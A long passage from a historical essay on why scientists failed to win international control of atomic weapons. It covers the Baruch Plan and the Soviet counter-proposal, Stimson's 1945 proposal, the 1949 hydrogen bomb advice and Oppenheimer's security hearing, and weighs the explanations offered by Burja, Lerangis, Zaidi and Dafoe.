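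The board left the dates open because it believed the order and timing of the steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the finished system worked. That was true of the engineering, but it is hard to see why the Soviet government would have separated the two questions. Timing was the most important question for Moscow, because for an unknown number of years it would have had to let foreigners survey its territory and give up its own programme while a rival kept the bomb.

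### How control passed to Baruch

Oppenheimer lost control of the plan gradually. The board showed a first draft to Acheson's committee in early March and revised it twice after long discussions. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, the committee insisted on a step-by-step transition. Groves, who had held back Szilard's petition the year before, signed the letter recommending the final version. Byrnes then published the report with a foreword describing it as a basis for discussion, not a statement of policy.

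The decisive change came in March, when Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Summerscales writes that Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests and would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. From then on Oppenheimer could only advise. According to a note to Admiral Leahy's reply, Baruch wrote to seven senior generals and admirals in May for their views on control and on how to outlaw war itself. The physicist Richard Tolman was with the delegation at a meeting in August, but Oppenheimer is not on the attendance list in the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946).

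Baruch was not free to start again, because the report was already public. OSTI's *International Control* describes him as boxed in by it, and says that after several months of argument he accepted most of it as his own. He presented his version on 14 June. A comparison of *The Baruch Plan* with the original shows these changes:

- Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. He listed five kinds, from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority, and suggested that individuals might stand trial on the principles applied at Nuremberg.
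- No country could use its veto to protect a violator. He limited this to atomic energy, but it still meant changing how the great powers had agreed to run the Security Council.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. The board and Acheson's committee had left the date open.
- The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and "dominion" over raw materials. These looser terms replaced the board's plan for it to own or lease the ore and run all the mines.
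- He wanted guarantees against other weapons too, including biological ones and gas, and perhaps against war itself.

OSTI counts only the penalties as a major change, and says the original plan deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. But the board had written about countermeasures after a seizure, though it had not fixed penalties or said who would impose them. Summerscales also credits Baruch with adding mandatory inspection and calls the earlier plan trust-based. This is misleading because the board had provided for inspection and built the whole plan around the danger of relying on good faith.

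At a press conference on 20 June 1946, Truman said he endorsed Baruch's proposals. When a reporter began to ask about the provisions on the veto, Truman replied, "Including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946).

### The American and Soviet proposals

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Under the proposal, international control would come afterwards.

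| Issue | American proposal, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty setting up the Authority, which would begin with the world's uranium and thorium | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once control is effective | The United States destroys them before control begins |
| Mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Control of materials comes after disarmament |
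| Punishment | Fixed penalties, with no veto for violators | The great powers keep their veto |
| Who takes the first risk | The Soviet Union, which admits foreign surveyors while America has the bomb | The United States, which disarms before it can check on Soviet work |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would keep building a bomb in secret after the United States had destroyed its own bombs, and the Soviet Union did have a secret programme. The Soviet government had as much reason to doubt that the United States would ever declare the controls effective and disarm.

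### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the talks

Several governments approved Baruch's proposals at once, but the United States and the Soviet Union barely changed their positions. Some American officials were already uneasy about the plan's emphasis on penalties. On 27 June, the *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson that it was unwise to bring up enforcement before the Commission had explored what an international authority would do.

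By November, Acheson thought Baruch had led the United States into a dead end. John Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records three hours of his reasoning. No sheriff could arrest a great power, Acheson said, so no penalty was automatic. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would divide into two blocs and there would be war, with or without a clause on the veto. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk". He also said that one of Baruch's aides, Herbert Swope, was sick of the penalties and the veto and wanted to get away from both.

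Baruch wanted to force a vote. Acheson preferred to let a committee study what national or international control would mean at each stage, from mining to the final use of the material. He thought the study might take thirty to ninety days. He also knew that the British disagreed with Baruch. But Herbert Marks, Acheson's assistant, argued strongly for a showdown because the Soviet government would not consider international control with adequate safeguards. The officials agreed to let Baruch have his vote as long as he treated it as a review of progress and not a final break.

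The Commission adopted its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *The Manhattan Project* gives the date as 31 December, which was probably when the report went to the Security Council. The terms, as described in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, gave Baruch most of what he wanted. The treaty would ban the use of the veto to protect a wilful violator, and the Commission would decide when each stage was complete. A grave violation might also give other countries the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter.

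Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman took the vote as a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal, but the vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement. The Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March, and a second report in September led to no decision either. In its third report, on 7 May 1948, the Commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed for more negotiations, but Wu records that the talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet bomb test.

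### Whether Baruch's changes killed the plan

There is a reasonable case against Baruch. Summerscales reports that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected the Baruch Plan immediately. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the United Nations, where most members sided with the United States, as the December vote showed. If Acheson was right, Baruch also gained very little by attacking the veto, because the Americans would have decided for themselves whether to respond to the seizure of a plant, regardless of the Security Council's veto rules.

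But the original plan contained most of what the Soviet Union objected to. It too would have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory, put mines and plants there under international ownership and let the United States keep its bombs for an unstated period. Gromyko's counter-proposal challenged the order of these steps, which the board and Acheson's committee had set. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained in December on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, but was also unwilling to give up its veto.

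Hancock recorded that at the meeting on 5 April, before Baruch had changed the plan, Oppenheimer called the proposed system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer still wanted to make an honourable offer, to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. It may not have been willing on any terms. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes more broadly that nations put their security ahead of cooperation.

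So the original plan would probably have failed as well. Baruch's changes did more harm to Oppenheimer's idea of using the offer as a test. If Stalin had refused a plan that left out the veto clause and set a firm date for American disarmament, his refusal would have been fairly clear evidence that he did not want international control. Instead, the Soviet Union could object to the veto clause and the American bombs, and nobody learned how it would have answered a better offer. The board shares the blame, because it had not set a date for disarmament either. Wu criticises the Americans more generally for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

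Oppenheimer later dismissed the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the negotiations failed, but that Americans also had to ask what they had done wrong. He thought they should have approached the Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, instead of working through United Nations bodies with little power. Bohr had urged Roosevelt to make such an approach in 1944, before the United States had a bomb to give up.

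### Request, channel and outcome

Oppenheimer and the board asked for more than Bohr, Franck or Szilard had, since their plan required every country to give up its uranium mines and its most important atomic plants. They also had the best access to government. The State Department had commissioned their work, Acheson's committee met them repeatedly, and their report reached the people in charge. They finished it three months before the American delegate had to present a plan, which was early enough to influence the American proposal but late to influence the Soviet Union, whose own bomb programme was already well under way.

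Truman controlled American policy, and he chose Baruch to negotiate and endorsed his changes. The plan also needed Stalin's agreement, and no American could make that decision for him. The board made its central idea, international ownership or management of dangerous activities, official American policy within three months. But the negotiations produced no treaty and no Authority, and the United States kept its bombs.

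## First explanation: the scientists had access but no authority

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that the scientists failed because they lacked the authority to make decisions. Their case study, *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, was written for Burja's consultancy, Bismarck Analysis. According to Langosco's review, *Linkpost* (2022), they conclude that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it, and that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough. They grant that people who understand how leaders decide have a better chance, but such people still depend on whoever holds power, whose judgement can be capricious.

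Langosco separated this strong claim from a weaker one, that anyone who wants influence needs a good model of the institutions they work in or with. He accepted the weaker claim but was not fully convinced of the strong one. The weaker claim implies that an insider should study how the organisation makes decisions, while the strong one implies that study will not help much and the insider should try to get the decision-maker's job.

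### The case for the strong claim

Bohr is the best evidence for this explanation. He had as much prestige as any living scientist and spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt apparently agreed with him, but within a month signed an agreement at Hyde Park that took the opposite position. A better argument would not have helped, because Bohr was not there to make it and could not appeal the decision. Oppenheimer's 1946 plan became the basis of American policy, but Truman then handed it to Baruch. Even after an adviser persuades someone with authority, that person can reconsider whenever the subject comes up again.

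Lerangis takes the argument further in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). Szilard arrived in Berlin in 1920 without credentials and won the respect of the leading physicists by talking to them. He thought the same kind of open discussion would solve political problems. In the 1920s he planned a "Bund", an order of gifted and unselfish people who would guide public affairs. In Washington, however, officials judged a proposal partly by who brought it and through what channel. Early in 1941 a scientist in England urged Conant to speed up work on fission. Conant later wrote that the man's complaints were "out of channels", so he ended the conversation and forgot about it. When Ernest Lawrence pressed a similar case, Bush replied that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could either use the internal procedure or stay outside.

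Bush and Conant had reasons for this. They had to sort through many proposals, each of which its sponsors claimed was vital to the war. They also believed that a large organisation would stop working if people could change its policy by bypassing the chain of responsibility. Being right does little to help an adviser in such a system, because officials cannot yet tell which advisers are right.

Officials also distinguished technical advice from political advice. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's manner and his "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression on him. In State Department minutes from October 1945, one official complained that the "smaller fry" among the scientists were restive and did not know what they wanted, but he accepted the scientists' unanimous estimate that the secret of making the bomb would last only five to fifteen years.

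Bush's career fits the strong claim less well. In 1940 he was running a research institute in Washington and wanted a new weapons research agency that would report directly to the President. He won over people in the armed services, Congress and the administration, above all Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, who prepared the President for a meeting at which Bush got approval in less than ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who called this an end run around established channels. Palladium credits his success to his understanding of government, his social position and his well-organised colleagues, which is the weak claim. A defender of the strong claim could answer that Bush asked for authority and that his influence lasted because he got it, but he got it by persuading someone else. He also left most policy questions to generals and statesmen, so his success does not show that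 a scientist with his skills could have stopped the bombing of Japan.

### The 1939 letter and the MAUD report

People without authority had also helped to start the bomb project. Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, brought him the letter Szilard had drafted and Einstein had signed, and persuaded him to act on it. According to Palladium, Roosevelt may never have read the letter. In an accompanying note, Szilard had suggested a liaison between the government and the nuclear scientists, implicitly recommending himself. Instead, the administration set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran of the federal research bureaucracy. Its Army member told Szilard that it took two wars to learn whether a weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it.

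The letter got the government involved in fission research, but it did not produce a serious attempt to build a bomb. The 1941 MAUD report, written by a committee of scientists working for the British government, did much more to bring one about. It stated that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and would be decisive in the war.

They also supplied an idea that the Americans had missed, which was to design the bomb around fast neutrons. Uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily, so it was natural to design a bomb around those. But in such a bomb, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. According to Ord, the American programme went two years without considering fast neutrons, until the British explained the problem and its solution.

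Accounts differ on how the British findings led the United States to act. Ord writes that Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence about the results, and the two men argued for them in Washington. Palladium puts more weight on procedure, noting that Bush disregarded an unofficial copy of the report and went to the President only when the official one arrived months later. Both accounts can be true. Oliphant and Lawrence probably made Bush more willing to believe the report, and the official copy gave him something he could act on. Roosevelt approved the expansion in a single meeting. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before its major commitment to the bomb and $1.8 billion in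 the three years after.

These cases do not refute the strong claim outright, because Burja and Lerangis wrote about *reliable* influence. The 1939 letter led to a weak committee, and Briggs nearly buried the MAUD report. Still, scientists with no power to decide helped bring about one of the largest decisions of the war.

The scientists probably got different results because they asked for different things. Roosevelt already wanted to defeat Germany, and some scientists told him about a new danger and a way to meet it. Bohr asked him to confide in Stalin, which conflicted with Roosevelt's commitments to Churchill. This suggests that leaders accept advice that serves their existing aims. It would also explain why Szilard got the government to act in 1939 but not in 1945, even though he had no more authority the first time.

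### Stimson's proposal of September 1945

Stimson came to share much of Bohr's view, and he was Secretary of War. In a paper he gave Truman at Potsdam in July 1945, he had still been cautious. He doubted that the United States could safely share its discovery until Russia put into effect the constitutional change he had in mind, and he wondered how to use the American head start to bring about that change.

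By September he had concluded that the bomb would not work as a lever of that kind. He set out a different policy in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September. After talking to the British, the United States would make the Soviet Union a direct offer:

- The Americans would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and Russia agreed to do the same.
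- They would impound their existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of the others.
- The three countries might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help Russia get a bomb a little sooner. He cared less about whether Russia took four years or twenty to build one than about whether it would be a willing partner by then. He expected Soviet distrust to grow if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". Above all, he insisted that the offer come from the United States rather than a conference of nations, because he thought the Soviet government would not take a conference's loose debates seriously.

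Unlike Bohr, Stimson had no difficulty getting a hearing. According to OSTI, Truman told him he agreed that the United States must take Russia into its confidence. The cabinet discussed the matter on 21 September, Stimson's seventy-eighth birthday and last day in office. OSTI calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, but the minutes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* show that six people, including Acheson, plainly agreed with Stimson. Three opposed him: the Treasury secretary, Fred Vinson, the attorney general, Tom Clark, and the agriculture secretary, Clinton Anderson. Three more preferred to wait, although one of them agreed with Stimson in principle.

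Much of the support may not have been for Stimson's plan, since the discussion was mainly about sharing information. Vinson asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing. Truman had to point out that they were considering sharing only scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. After the meeting, Patterson again endorsed the direct approach in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and noted that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to make bombs.

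Truman did not adopt the plan. In his message to Congress on 3 October, he called for international arrangements, but he named Britain and Canada as the first countries to consult and left out the Soviet Union. Public opinion may have influenced him. OSTI cites polls from late September in which about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets. Byrnes was also against international consultation. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him telling colleagues on 10 October that he had begged Stimson not to recommend it and would plead with the President not to push it. He first wanted to see whether the powers could work out a decent peace.

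Burja and Lerangis could fairly reply that Stimson was not the decision-maker either. He was also leaving office, so he could not use his position to follow up on the proposal. But if a Secretary of War whom the President listened to does not count as having authority, the strong claim nearly reduces to the point that only the President can be sure of influencing his own decisions, which is true but tells an adviser very little.

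Bush had more success a few weeks later. On 3 November Byrnes asked him for a policy paper, because the British and Canadian prime ministers were about to arrive in Washington. According to OSTI, Bush proposed first opening laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchanging industrial information, and finally agreeing to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, with inspectors to check compliance. He wanted to work through the United Nations, which Stimson had warned against. Truman and Byrnes liked the plan, and Bush drafted most of the declaration that the three leaders issued.

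Bush had less formal power than Stimson had held in September, yet he wrote the policy. Byrnes particularly liked the United Nations route because it put off direct dealings with the Soviet Union. His remarks of 10 October show that he had wanted delay before Bush wrote anything. Without such evidence, the claim that leaders take advice that suits them can easily become circular, because one infers that the advice suited a leader from the fact that he took it.

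### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

In 1946, Congress created the General Advisory Committee to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which gave scientists the regular channel for giving advice that they had lacked during the war. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, a fission explosion would cause nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to fuse and release energy.

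Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) favoured producing more fissionable material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The members thought an energetic programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, although nobody could be sure that a design worked without building and testing it. Once designers solved the problem of ignition, they could make the bomb bigger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap, and the only limit was the difficulty of delivering it.

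None of the eight would endorse developing the weapon as a high priority, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They argued that a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They also expected the bomb to turn world opinion against the United States. The Russians might build one anyway, but the six argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. They thought the United States could set an example of limits on war by holding back.

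Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language in their minority opinion, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the President to publicly condemn the weapon and invite other nations to join in renouncing it, and the main report describes their commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. They thought such a pledge could be useful even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. Unlike the majority's unconditional promise, this proposal gave Truman something to try before he decided.

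The Commission usually decided for itself whether to develop new weapons. This time the commissioners wrote, in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Lilienthal, now the Commission's chairman, sided with the General Advisory Committee. The military chiefs, influential members of Congress and several scientists, including Teller and Lawrence, pressed for the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on it would go ahead.

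This is strong evidence that expertise and a formal channel are not enough. The committee had been asked for its advice and gave it before the decision, and no member favoured the crash programme. But Teller and Lawrence had no authority to decide the matter either, and Truman chose the course they wanted. Lack of authority therefore cannot explain why the committee lost to them. Truman's aims explain the outcome better, since the Soviet test had just ended the American monopoly and he wanted to stay ahead.

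The quality of the advice does not seem to have determined the outcome. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. However, the majority had underestimated Soviet progress. It thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but they tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, less than a year after the first full American test.

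### Oppenheimer's security hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges cited his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and a special board heard the case the following spring.

The 1949 advice had been confidential, but the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, now cross-examined Oppenheimer on its exact words. In testimony printed in TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that his opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". Robb reminded him that he had signed a statement saying a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. He also had trouble defending his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee in 1945, had missed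 the meeting and had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not bring himself to oppose the work.

In June 1954 the Commission voted four to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority cited his character and associations and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb were the reason, so it is too simple to say that he lost his clearance for giving unwelcome advice. But that advice took up a good deal of the hearing. The decision ended his access to secret information and his work as a government adviser, and he had no comparable power over the Commission.

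### What authority explains

Lack of authority explains well how the scientists lost, because officials could set aside an agreement or a petition without having to give them a reason. It is much less useful for predicting which advice a leader will take. In July 1945 Truman backed Stimson on sparing Kyoto, but by October he had passed over Stimson's proposal on Russia. Stimson held the same office when he gave both pieces of advice.

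Having authority also doesn't ensure the result one wants. Truman could not make Stalin accept international control, and he depended on other people for basic facts. At another cabinet meeting recorded by the Truman Library, he said he did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

That dependence gave scientists some influence, though it is hard to trace. When Patterson supported Stimson, he relied on estimates by scientists, industrialists and Army officers that Russia could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years, and on the scientists' warning that atomic war might end civilisation. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* reports that an all-day talk with Szilard in March 1944 stimulated Bush, who then proposed policies for international control with Conant. Stimson's change of mind in 1945 also shows that a leader's aims can change, so the rule that leaders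 take only advice that suits them is also too strict.

A more general objection to Burja and Lerangis is that one episode cannot establish a law about influence. The wartime attempts all took place within about fifteen months, concerned the same secret weapon, and went through a small group of officials under two presidents, so they were not independent trials. They are also famous partly because they failed. Showing that advisers are unreliable in general would require counting the times leaders did what their advisers wanted, including the routine cases that historians ignore. Some successes are well known too. Scientists who had no authority to make treaties warned governments about damage to the ozone layer, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible.

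The weak claim needs less evidence, and the record supports it. Szilard did not know how important Byrnes was when he went to see him, while Bush knew whom to win over before he met Roosevelt. But understanding government well was not always enough. Stimson, who had first been Secretary of War in 1911 and knew Washington as well as anyone, still could not get Truman to make the offer to Moscow.

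## Second explanation: Soviet rivalry and wartime momentum left little to influence

Stimson's failure in September 1945 also fits a bleaker explanation: no adviser could have succeeded, however skilled or powerful. On this view, rivalry with the Soviet Union ruled out international control, and by the summer of 1945 the war and the bomb project had too much momentum for anyone to prevent the weapon's use. These two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. Stalin's wishes had little to do with whether the United States bombed Hiroshima, and a President who decided against using the bomb that August might still have failed to get a treaty on international control in 1946.

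### Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe gave the most detailed version of the rivalry argument in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studied the period for lessons about governing AI and other dangerous technologies. They relied mainly on the work of historians, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and on some original documents. They acknowledged that historians knew much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. They also warned that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore treated the failure of control as weak evidence by itself, and looked instead at how officials formed beliefs and made choices.

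Zaidi and Dafoe were surprised that international control got as far as it did. No other weapon in the 1940s prompted such intrusive plans, and the United Nations Charter placed no comparable obligations on its members. They thought governments considered these plans because the bomb was so destructive and because the war had discredited ordinary politics. But support was shallow. Some powerful officials backed control because voters liked it, or because they expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations.

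In late 1945 public opinion led Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return, but after newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, it pushed him towards greater secrecy. The polls were not very coherent. In September 1945 most Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, yet about 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. The next month, 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

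Secrecy did more lasting damage, because it let a few people win arguments by claiming to know more than their opponents. From November 1945 Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and Szilard had disagreed with him, but security rules had made it hard for them to press their case. Zaidi and Dafoe traced Truman's early confidence in a long monopoly directly to Groves. American officers also didn't know how few bombs they had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

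Zaidi and Dafoe rated the scientists' contribution highly. The scientists predicted the Soviet bomb better than Groves did, and nobody could have written the Acheson–Lilienthal Report without a physicist. But they were outside Truman's inner circle, so the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared.

### Why better policymaking might not have helped

Zaidi and Dafoe doubted that international control would have been achieved in 1945 or 1946 even if a better-run government had avoided many of these apparent mistakes. They called the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes, so removing one would not have changed the result.

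One cause was that any agreement had to take effect in stages, and each stage would favour one side. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, complained in 1946 that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan asked it to give up both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue with the plan.

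Inspection created a deeper problem, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet plants. The Soviets had grounds to fear this, since several American generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Any negotiator would have faced the same difficulty, and good drafting could not have removed it.

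Advisers could not be sure how the government would respond to better information, which might have made things worse. American officials were complacent about an arms race because they expected to win it easily. As late as 1948, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. If Truman had known how fast the Soviet programme was moving, he might have tried harder to reach an agreement, but Zaidi and Dafoe suggested that credible intelligence could also have triggered a war.

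Zaidi and Dafoe thought that control would have required very different circumstances. Their examples included a Soviet Union that accepted a junior place in the world, fewer conflicts between US and Soviet interests in Europe and Asia, equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces, and policymakers who were far more worried about an arms race.

That last possibility weakens their conclusion somewhat. Bohr, Franck and Szilard were trying to make leaders worry about an arms race, so it is odd to list that worry with changes that no adviser could bring about. Stimson's views changed a great deal between July and September 1945. One convert was not enough, but his case shows that persuasion could change at least part of what the study treats as background.

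### Stalin's decisions after Hiroshima

Stalin made Soviet atomic policy himself, so the rivalry argument depends heavily on what he wanted. In August 1945 he launched a crash programme to build the bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the historian David Holloway examined cables from Stalin's personal archive. Zaidi and Dafoe relied on historians who think Stalin did not much fear the bomb's effects or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to make up the difference with larger conventional forces. He treated scientific exchange as a way to extract American knowledge and did not want foreign inspectors in his country.

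The Soviet programme was expensive for a country ruined by the war. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimated that it cost more than the American programme. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale, but there is no sign that these difficulties made Stalin more interested in a treaty.

Cables from late 1946 show how Soviet leaders handled the negotiations. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet position was weak because the country seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic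 bombs "and perhaps something else". American delegates objected that Molotov's proposals did not cover control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

Molotov asked for this change because the Americans were gaining a political advantage, and he wanted the inspectors to work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The change can still be read as a real concession, since the Soviet proposal of June had put disarmament first and left control vague. But Stalin also wanted to keep the United States from benefiting politically from its monopoly, as Holloway pointed out in the Wilson Center article, and a reasonable-looking counter-proposal served that purpose whether or not anyone accepted it. A Soviet directive of November 1948 in the University of Maryland Digital Archive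 similarly rejected production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons.

Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal in June 1946, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". People usually quote Gromyko as evidence that Stalin could not have been persuaded, and he was well placed to know. But his second remark suggests that Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons. If so, a believable American offer might have had some influence on him, though it is hard to imagine what would have made one believable by 1946.

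### The approach nobody tried

All of this evidence about Stalin's decisions comes from after Hiroshima. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to approach Stalin in 1944, before the bomb existed, but no one did. Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion about better policymaking covers only 1945 and 1946, so it does not show whether an approach in 1944 would have failed.

1944 may have been a better time. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the disputes over Poland and Romania had not yet hardened. Stalin's nuclear programme was small. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb, so in that respect they were closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe thought would have made a bargain easier.

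But several of the obstacles already existed. Stalin's weapons programme dated from 1943, so he wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one, long before Hiroshima. An inspector who could find a secret plant could have given away its location as easily in 1944 as in 1946. Stalin's spies could also tell him that the parity was about to end, and he would have had difficulty checking a promise from Roosevelt to share control of a weapon that only the United States was close to building.

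A different American president might not have helped either. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that Roosevelt would probably have conducted atomic policy differently from Truman if he had lived. But they also quoted the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who believe that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt was at the end of his.

An approach in 1944 would probably have failed as well, but this is much less certain than the judgement about 1946. It is inferred from Stalin's later conduct, which was partly a reaction to what the Americans had done in the meantime.

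### How use became the default

The momentum argument concerns the use of the bomb on Japan and does not depend on Soviet rivalry. By the spring of 1945 the United States was going to use the bomb unless somebody stopped it. Opponents had to get a busy government to reverse a course that supporters could simply let continue.

Money was one reason. As Byrnes had told Szilard in May, Congress would want to see a return on its two billion dollars. If officials had left a finished weapon unused while Americans were dying, they would also have had to explain that decision, perhaps to the families of the dead.

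The planning had also gone a long way before anyone consulted the new President. The engineers had to choose a fuse, and one that sets off a bomb high above the ground suits a wide target full of buildings. Officers had trained crews, built a base in the Pacific and drawn up target lists. Each step was reasonable if the bomb was going to be used, and each made it a little harder to treat its use as an open question. The order of 25 July then covered the first bomb and all later ones as they became ready, so nobody had to go back to Truman before dropping the second.

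Routine bombing of cities had already removed what might have been the strongest moral barrier to using the atomic bomb. In one night in March 1945, American aircraft burned a large part of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people. By the time the atomic bomb was ready, they had firebombed most of Japan's large cities. An official who had accepted those raids was unlikely to see the destruction of one more city as a new kind of act, even if a single aircraft carried it out.

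The military planned both to use the atomic bomb and to invade Japan, while continuing the blockade and waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war. Later accounts often describe a choice between bombing and invading, but there was no meeting at which Truman weighed one against the other.

Officials favoured using the bomb for different reasons. Some wanted to end the war before an invasion, and some hoped to end it before the Soviet Union had much say in Asia. Byrnes thought the bomb would impress Moscow. Others believed, as Compton did, that people would take the danger of atomic war seriously only after seeing it. This range of reasons made the policy very hard to argue against. The Franck committee, for example, had a good answer to Byrnes, but a reader who accepted it could still support the bombing to save American soldiers.

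### What Truman decided

Alex Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) makes the strongest recent case that Truman did not choose to use the bomb in any ordinary sense. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026) says the book describes a project that was "essentially self-sustaining" when Truman inherited it, and that his input was neither sought nor needed. Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman* quotes Groves describing the President's role as "one of noninterference". The history site Not Even Past similarly finds very little documentary evidence that Truman ever made an affirmative decision.

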